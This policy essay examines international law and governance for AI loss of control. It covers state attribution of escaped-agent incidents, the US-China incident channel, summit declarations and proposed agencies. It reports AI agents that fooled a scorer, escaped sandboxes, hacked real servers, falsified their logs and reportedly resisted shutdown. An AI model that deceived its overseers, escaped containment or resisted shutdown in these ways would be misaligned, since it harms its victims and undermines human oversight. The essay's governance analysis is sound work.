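AI developers profit from making their models more capable, whereas nobody profits from making an asteroid impact more likely. A threshold that halts a release therefore costs the developer a great deal of money, which gives it a strong incentive to dispute where the threshold lies or whether its model has crossed it.

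An asteroid does not react to what people do, so the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) could publish everything it knew about 2024 YR4, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) could put off its decision for three months, without affecting the asteroid's path. An escaped AI agent could read a public warning about it and use a similar delay to copy itself.

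## Telling a runaway AI system from an attack by a state

A break-in by an AI agent immediately raises the suspicion that a rival state sent it, which an incoming asteroid does not. Suppose an agent under test at an American company gets into the control centre of a Chinese power grid. Parts of the grid fail, and the US government tells China that nobody ordered the break-in. The roles could be reversed. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a US security company found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test.

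In the closest real case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, and the news came out during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *US v China*, 2026). As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China would have had more reason to. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

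### Why a denial proves little

A government would deny ordering the attack whether or not it had done so. If Chinese analysts initially thought there was a 30% chance that the break-in was an accident, the denial should therefore leave their estimate at 30%.

Evidence that is hard to fake would change it. If an innocent government could produce convincing logs 80% of the time and a guilty one could forge them 10% of the time, the probability of an accident after seeing such logs is

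(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

That still leaves nearly a one in four chance of an attack. If a guilty government could forge the logs half the time, the probability of an accident would be only 41%. If the US government produced no logs, that probability would fall from 30% to about 9%, even if the real reason was that the developer had kept poor records. OpenAI, for example, unintentionally erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt its package store in early July.

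Believing the denial too easily is also dangerous, because it would give states an easy excuse. Under the deterrence formula for nuclear inspections, if a state's gain from cheating equals its penalty, it refrains when the chance of being penalized is above 50%. Suppose victims trace 60% of attacks but accept the claim that the AI acted alone in a quarter of those cases. Only 45% of attacks then bring a penalty, so such a state can expect to gain by attacking.

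In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai consider cases in which a government has only minutes to decide whether it is under attack. Sisson warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control.

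A third party could also be responsible. Nuclear strategists call a war between two nuclear powers "catalytic" when someone else, usually a smaller state or a terrorist group, provokes it for their own benefit. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) suggests that an AI system could be that third party. He acknowledges that the idea is speculative, and none of the incidents of 2026 involved an agent that was trying to start a war. But an agent could cause a crisis without that goal just by breaking into the wrong network.

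### When a state answers for an AI system

The main rules on attribution are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. International courts treat many of the articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The articles set no general requirement of intent, so whether intent matters depends on the obligation.

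Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army, ministries and intelligence services. Under Article 7, this holds even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The articles were written with people in mind, but if a program is a means by which an organ acts, a state cannot avoid responsibility for a military AI system that exceeds its orders by arguing that the system acted alone.

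By contrast, a private company's conduct counts as the state's under Article 8 only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied a strict test of control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court held that it was not responsible for their abuses without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that test, a government does not become responsible for a developer's AI agents just because it buys the developer's products or owns some of its shares.

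Even direct instructions may not make a state responsible for what a private party does. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives *lawful* instructions to a private party does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. If the US government had paid the company in the example to test its model in a closed environment, and the agent had escaped, the break-in would probably not count as an act of the United States.

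The excuse is therefore most useful to a state that works through a private developer. If the state secretly ordered the attack, Article 8 makes it responsible, but the victim has to prove the order. Under Article 11, a state is also responsible for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The ICJ applied this principle to Iran in 1980, after the country's leaders endorsed the students' seizure of the US embassy in Tehran.

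A victim state that guesses wrong may itself break the law. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a victim may take only against a state that is actually responsible. The commission warns that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk. The standard of evidence for using force is also high. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 after a missile hit one ship and a mine hit another. In 2003 the ICJ rejected the US claim of self-defence, partly because there was not enough evidence that Iran was behind those attacks. It called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Early evidence about an AI agent would often be weaker than that.

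### The duty of due diligence

A state can breach its duty of due diligence by failing to take reasonable measures, even if it did not order the break-in. To prove this breach, the victim doesn't have to show that the company acted for the state.

The rule goes back to a dispute over a private smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose sulphur fumes drifted across the border and damaged farms in the United States. An arbitration tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause such injury if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". It also limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to monitor them. An AI tribunal could likewise order a state to make a developer monitor its agents.

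The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 dealt with an unknown culprit. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known of the minefield, and it had failed to warn the ships. The court said that a state must not "knowingly" allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states. It also allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. The same approach would help a country whose attacker's logs are all in another country's data centre.

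But the word "knowingly" creates a bad incentive, because a government that requires no incident reports will know less and could plead ignorance. It is also easy to accuse a government of knowing. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". China called the claims groundless. Awareness alone would not make the companies' conduct attributable to China under Article 8. It could matter under the *Corfu Channel* rule, but only if the companies had violated another state's rights and not just a website's terms of use.

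The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change makes ignorance a weaker excuse for states. The court found that a state can breach its duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and that it must seek out relevant scientific information. Applied to AI, the question would be whether the United States had required developers to contain and monitor their agents. However, the opinion is not binding and concerns environmental harm. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands hold that it is, while Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific rule.

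If the developer and its government had both taken every reasonable measure, the government would owe no compensation under this duty. The owner of the damaged power grid would have to sue the company or bear the loss.

### Cosmos 954 and liability without fault

Space law closes that gap with the no-fault rule that may also cover a diverted asteroid. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, has someone else launch it, or provides the territory or facility, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming a private rocket company. If one satellite damages another in orbit, liability requires fault.

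On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Searchers recovered debris from a vast area, some of it radioactive enough to kill. Canada divided the search and clean-up into two phases and claimed only the extra costs they caused.

| Phase (1978) | Total cost | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
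| April to October | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
| Both | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 |

Canada claimed 43% of what it had spent. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay $3 million without accepting liability, about half of the claim and 21% of the total cost. Absolute liability did not produce full payment, but it kept the Soviet engineers' intent and negligence out of the dispute.

A similar rule for AI would make the excuse much less useful. If the US government owed China for the damaged grid whether or not anyone had given an order, it would save no money by claiming an accident. It would still want China to believe the claim, since disbelief might lead to sanctions or a counterattack.

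The rule depends on knowing whose object it was, which was never in doubt with Cosmos 954. States must register their satellites, and several countries track them, but nobody tracks AI agents in this way. A treaty would also have to specify whether the "launching state" is the one where the developer trained the model, the one where someone ran it, or both. It would need a wider definition of damage than the Liability Convention's, which covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. Canada had to argue that contaminated land was damaged property, and a hospital that spends a month checking its servers for a hidden agent might find it harder to argue that its property was damaged.

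Governments would probably resist accepting liability for private AI agents. When the Space Liability Convention was signed in 1972, few states could launch anything into space, and most launches were their own. Thousands of companies now run AI agents. A state might accept liability for a small number of registered frontier developers, much as the nuclear conventions make plant operators liable, and then recover the money from them.

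### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to face the opening case, have started on a more modest answer, a notification system. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng proposed it ahead of the September summit. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, each country could warn the other about rogue AI anywhere in the world and notify it when its own autonomous system had done something the other might mistake for an attack.

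The leaders' announcement was shorter. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers to "AI"; the Chinese text has "AI incidents". The governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) finds no means of enforcement or verification in these arrangements.

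Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", neither of which is incident reporting. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the two sides still had to work out the details of the channel, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. That morning Trump had told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI.

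Nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the trigger to be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but Triolo's would let the two sides talk when a warning is most useful, such as after an agent has entered a power grid's network but before it has cut the power.

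It is equally unclear who would answer. Triolo suggests technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators, while Sisson wants both leaders to hear quickly of any incident that involves nuclear command systems. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and authorise action, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

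The officials at each end may also have no information to pass on. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British ones released one. China has stricter rules on testing and traceability but divides supervision among several bodies. In November a US task force discussed standards for reporting incidents, but the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

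Nothing published obliges either side to do anything after an alert. A government could receive one, thank the caller and leave the agent running.

### Human control over military decisions

The Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding on a different problem, human control of military AI. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's wording is broader and describes a proposal rather than an agreement. No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders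 agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding would go further than the principle that President Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Both governments could keep this promise and still face the opening case. The promise restricts what commanders may delegate, but the agent in the power grid belongs to a company and carries out no military decision. The promise does not cover how to contain a system that has escaped its developer.

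The understanding could still help with the excuse problem, because a state that has promised not to let its military AI act alone can hardly claim innocence by saying that a military system did so. The two sides would need the shared definition of "meaningful human control" that Jiang proposes. Otherwise, either could claim that a system acting autonomously was under human control.

Human involvement also does not guarantee that errors are caught early. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* recounts a CNN investigation into one such error. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story. According to the investigation, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used a chatbot to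 prepare the report. People took part at every stage, but a closer review exposed the error only when aircraft were already in the air. Analysts who use similar tools to trace an AI attack could make similar mistakes.

### What each side could show the other

In the opening case, Chinese officials use the channel to ask whether the agent is American. Probably nobody would know yet. In July OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover that the agents were its own. An official who answered "no" in good faith on the first day would have to retract it the following week, and China would then have reason to doubt everything else the official had said. A better first message is "We are checking, and will call again in six hours", provided the government can make developers answer within that time.

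Once the company has found the agent, the US government could offer several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Nobody told it to enter the grid | Which hacking skills the developer tests |
| Logs and written reasoning | How it came to choose the grid | The model's methods, other victims and unpatched flaws |
| Records of the computing cluster | The run began as an ordinary test | The layout of the developer's network |
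| The model itself | Whether it does the same again without orders | The developer's most valuable product |
| The agent's access route and stolen passwords | The sender is willing to lose its access | The flaw it used |

Instructions and logs are the easiest evidence to forge. A developer could make forgery harder by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its logs every hour. The fingerprint would expose later changes without revealing the contents. But it cannot show that the logs were accurate or complete when the fingerprint was made, and some of the July agents falsified theirs. A state could also stage an innocent-looking test in advance as cover for an attack.

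China would also have to reveal information, because its experts would check the American logs against records from the grid, and their questions would show what China's sensors had caught and missed. Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that cooperation need not involve core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. That seems right for a fingerprint or a list of stolen passwords, but the full logs of a hacking test are sensitive almost by definition. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the governments protect such information. Both governments might accept a small joint team that could read the logs in a closed room without taking copies.

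The access route and passwords are probably the most persuasive evidence, and an innocent government loses the least by sharing them. If the US government stopped the agent and told China how to lock it out, it would give up the access an attacker wants to keep. Sharing this information is most persuasive in the first hours, because a spy who had already copied the grid's plans could hand over the passwords a week later and lose nothing.

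None of this works if neither government has the evidence. If an agent ran on a model anyone can download, using rented servers outside the US and China, a hosting company there would hold the logs. US and Chinese officials could then tell each other only that they did not know whose agent it was, and each side would have to decide whether to believe the other.

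## How governments have come to name loss of control since 2023

The United States and China both signed one of the earliest joint statements on loss of control, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Governments have since addressed the subject in other summit statements, in laws and at the UN. A few of these texts impose a duty or set up a body, and the rest only mention loss of control.

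### The summit statements

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Words on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | no | "evade human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | over 50 countries and the European Commission | no | yes | none |
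| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | yes | yes | none |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments said that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse" of the most advanced models or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said the harm could be catastrophic in either case. The signatories gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to publish their plans, so nobody took on a binding duty. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes the week of the summit, and the participants backed a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

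The leaders who met in Seoul six months later did not mention control in their declaration. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that their ministers' statement was much more specific than the Bletchley text. The ministers recognised severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting around protective measures, or copying itself without permission. Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. The distinction matters to an inspector because a model may be able to copy itself but never try, or may try often without having the skill. The ministers also spoke of preventing "misuse or misalignment".

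Governments at the Seoul summit planned to define thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. Separately, eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* reports that 16 companies promised not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks within limits. One of them was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. The companies would set the limits themselves, and no government could enforce the promise.

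The thresholds do not appear in the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers only civil uses of AI. Its signatories praise the two earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to the integrity of information. Krishnamurthy reported in *AI Action Summit* (2025) that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against too much regulation, while the British government complained that the text was vague on global governance and did too little about national security.

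In New Delhi a year later, governments said only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The declaration, which Bhavsar (2026) reprints in full in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Bhavsar's count of 88 signatory countries includes two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Aletihad (2026) reported that India held the text back for a day to collect more signatures.

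The wording may have shrunk partly because a text that 86 governments must accept tends to keep only what none of them objects to. The hosts' priorities also mattered. Britain had called a summit on safety, whereas France and India wanted to talk about jobs, energy and access to the technology. The US administration that signed at Bletchley and Seoul had also left office before the Paris summit.

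### What the scientists told them

Language on loss of control weakened in the summit texts but became more definite in the scientific reports that governments had asked for. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described loss of control as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". It found broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause this, but experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

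The 2026 edition still recorded such disagreement, but it now reported early signs of the abilities, though below the level required. Bengio presented it in New Delhi on 20 February. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he singled out AI agents that run for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with each other. The declaration that governments issued at the same summit does not mention any of these features, all of which played a part in the attack on Hugging Face five months later.

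Neither edition recommends policies, so governments could draw their own conclusions. Both describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for proof may be unprepared. Expert opinion in 2025 varied enough to support either choice.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a permanent body for this work, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel writes annual reports and shorter briefs, but it may not prescribe policy or cover military AI. Its findings inform a Global Dialogue among governments, which next meets in New York in May 2027, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

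In its preliminary report in July 2026, the panel said there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". According to Rudaw, the panel also found that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. The lack of a guarantee is weaker evidence than it sounds. Apollo Research points out that to be sure control will never fail, people would have to rule out every unknown way for a system to go wrong, and no complex technology has met that standard.

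### The brief of 21 September 2026

The panel's first brief dealt with the Hugging Face incident. It defines loss of control as any situation in which people can no longer reliably steer or stop an AI system, even if they might regain control later, so its definition is wider than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of a system that has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to do so. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes him saying that all three conditions came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". This slightly overstates the case, because the agents began in a test, although the servers they broke into were real.

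In the July case, the goal was to fool the scorer, the capability was the models' skill at hacking, and the environment was a sandbox from which they could reach the internet. If loss of control requires all three, a developer can prevent it by removing any one. An inspector can check the environment without determining a model's goal, so the environment is a good place for a regulator to start.

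The panel's default explanation for the incident is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that protective measures are not keeping pace with the models' abilities. It is more concerned that current training methods can give agents their own goals, and that such agents may hide what they do and break safety instructions they have understood. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf accept the first point and reject the second. Both can be true, and the brief does not treat them as competing explanations. A careless set-up is most dangerous when the agent inside it is trying to escape.

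The brief distinguishes what happened from what might follow. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Governments could easily make that mistake after an incident that ended without great damage. The brief suggests that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", because a local failure could spread across borders. In UN usage, collective security is the Security Council's responsibility, but the panel cannot put anything on the Council's agenda.

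### Laws that use the words

The phrase from Bletchley later became part of a legal duty in the European Union. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats almost word for word the reference to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It adds the risk that models copy themselves, which the G7 had listed in a code of conduct two days before the Bletchley summit opened. A recital only helps courts interpret a law, but Article 55 of the Act obliges companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. This duty began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that neglect it.

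The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet the duty. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine, including loss of control, defined as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and find another way to show that it does. The code is therefore closer to a rule than any of the summit texts.

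Even so, the reporting duty may have missed the most serious case so far. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts the testing of models before they reach the market. A regulator could reply that about 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but it would be odd for the duty to depend on that 5%.

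California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does better on this point because it covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

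Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report in July under that clause. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, provided this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This clause fits the July agents better because it requires no injury, though OpenAI could argue that the falsified records were meant for the scorer and not for OpenAI's staff.

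Apollo Research notes that a US Senate bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act, also refers to loss of control, and that policymakers have no shared understanding of the term. A company could therefore have lost control of a model under EU law but not under California law. Both laws place their duties on companies. None of the texts since Bletchley requires one state to warn or help another when an AI system escapes, unlike the conventions on nuclear accidents.

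### The Call for Control

On the day the panel published its brief, 22 leaders made a joint appeal at the UN's annual gathering in New York. They referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation, and insisted that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

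The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

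The third request is a real change from Bletchley, where governments spoke only of working through existing forums. But the leaders made no promises of their own, and "explore" is a cautious word. Their plan also depends on thresholds like those the ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by early 2025.

Twenty countries had signed at the launch. Many news reports said 22, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the text remained open to others. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Britain, South Korea, France and India, which hosted the four summits. By the Gomes estimate mentioned earlier, the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, so an institution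 started by the signatories would have at most a tenth of it to inspect.

### Objections from Washington and Beijing

The US government objects more to international bodies than to the idea that AI is dangerous. Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Aletihad. The United States still signed the declaration there, which did not establish any governance of AI.

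In September 2026 the United States took the same position to the G20, which it chaired that year. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington would press the other members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The ministers reached consensus on 2 September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's summary, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), describes agreed principles on investment, skills, standards and intellectual property, and has no heading on control.

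President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He argued on economic grounds, crediting AI with "extraordinary prosperity and growth" around the world in the longer version of the speech in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

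Rules that governments negotiate over years could easily be out of date for the models they govern, and a country that leads the field has the most to lose from them. But American aircraft makers have worked under ICAO's global standards since the 1940s and sold aircraft all over the world, so global rules need not stifle an industry. National rules also do little to protect a country when an AI agent abroad attacks its networks.

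The Trump administration has done more to change the vocabulary of AI than to build institutions for it. Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in October his government pressed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to do the same, according to The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026). The next opportunity for a joint statement was the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14–15 December. In early December, *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) reported that the United States had not invited the heads of the IMF and World Bank because it wanted to streamline the agenda, which made it unlikely that the summit would create a new AI body. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, chairs the G20 in 2027.

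China takes almost the opposite position. Its leaders speak readily of control and common rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, called for AI to remain under human control, and its official safety framework made preventing loss of control a principle in 2025. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific mechanism.

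Beijing resists anything that would hold back its own development. In its 2023 initiative, it opposed obstructing other countries' work on AI and disrupting the supply chain, evidently meaning American limits on chip sales. It would probably see a general slowdown in a similar way, since a slowdown would preserve the American lead. China therefore seems more likely to sign a treaty that regulates how developers contain their models than one that regulates how fast they may improve them.

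### The argument from present harms

Other critics think governments should talk less about loss of control. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to the British prime minister that the summit neglected people AI was already affecting, such as workers who could be fired by an algorithm. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a related point in London on the day the summit opened. She asked, if an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?"

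They argue that ministers have little time for AI, and that harms such as wrongful dismissal already have victims who can be named. They also object to the influence of the companies that build the largest models, because governments consult those same companies about the models' dangers. Khlaaf makes a related complaint that talk of autonomy relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

The record of the summits supports these critics less than one might expect. In Paris and New Delhi, governments moved towards the critics' agenda of jobs, access and public benefit, but the results were no more binding than before. The EU, by contrast, put rules on discrimination and systemic risk into the same law. Some measures also address both kinds of harm. A duty to report incidents, for example, would help both a patient misdiagnosed by a model and a company hacked by an agent. Hacking by agents is already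 a present harm too, as Hugging Face became a victim in July 2026.

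## What an international agency would need for misuse and for loss of control

The Call for Control, signed by leaders, asks UN members to explore an international institution for AI. It leaves open how far the institution should pursue people who abuse AI and how far it should deal with systems that act on their own. One agency could do both, but the work differs. Inspectors checking for misuse have to find something that a person is hiding, while those checking for loss of control have to find something that the developer itself may not have noticed.

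| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A mismatch between declarations and findings, or intelligence about a hidden project | An event, such as an agent entering an outside system, or a worrying test result |
| What inspectors examine | Chips, data centres and the security of model weights | The model's behaviour, the environment it runs in and the developer's monitoring |
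| Who has duties | States, chip makers and owners of large computing clusters | Developers, companies that run or host agents, and their governments |
| What they must disclose | Where chips are and how large training runs are | Incidents, near misses, test results and logs |
| Time to respond | Weeks or months for a hidden training run, less after a theft | Minutes to hours |
| Whether deterrence helps | Yes, if the offender has enough to lose | Only by making developers more careful |

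How fast an inspector must act depends on what the inspector is looking for. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the most capable models take months to train and occupy much of a company's computing power. An inspector who suspects a secret training run therefore has time to ask questions. Nobody had that much time to respond to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A thief who steals a finished model can also misuse it at once, so inspectors have the extra time only when they are looking for training runs.

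Disclosure is likely to cause the most resistance, because test results and logs reveal far more about a company's product than a list of chips does.

### Certifying states or inspecting companies

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, the kind of company these bodies would supervise. One of the four, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance, by methods ranging from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. It would act when a state fell short of the standards. Ideally it would include every country, though a smaller group of leading states might have to deal with urgent risks first.

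Whether this organisation would help with misuse or with loss of control depends on what its standards cover. A rule on guarding model weights mainly prevents theft and misuse, while a rule on monitoring agents mainly prevents loss of control. In either case, as Ho and colleagues admit, international standard-setting is slow, and models that led the field a year ago are already outdated and widely available.

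*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. It would check whether a state's rules for civilian AI meet international standards. Other states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* lists ICAO as one model for this approach. The paper argues that national rules alone are not enough, because AI can do harm across borders and its supply chains span many countries.

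The threat of losing trade gives a government a reason to regulate careless developers, which helps with both misuse and loss of control. But a certificate shows that a state has a regulator and rules, not that any particular model is under control. The United States had one of the world's most respected aviation regulators when the 737 MAX crashed. An import ban would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used a chatbot from an uncertified country to design a car part.

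Belfield wants inspectors to examine companies and data centres directly. His plan begins with national regulators, to which developers would submit a risk assessment before any very large training run, initially one above 10²⁶ operations (the individual calculations in training). The regulators could eventually refuse permission for a run, or halt one that broke the rules. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national regimes, check compliance and later inspect data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, members would export the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant.

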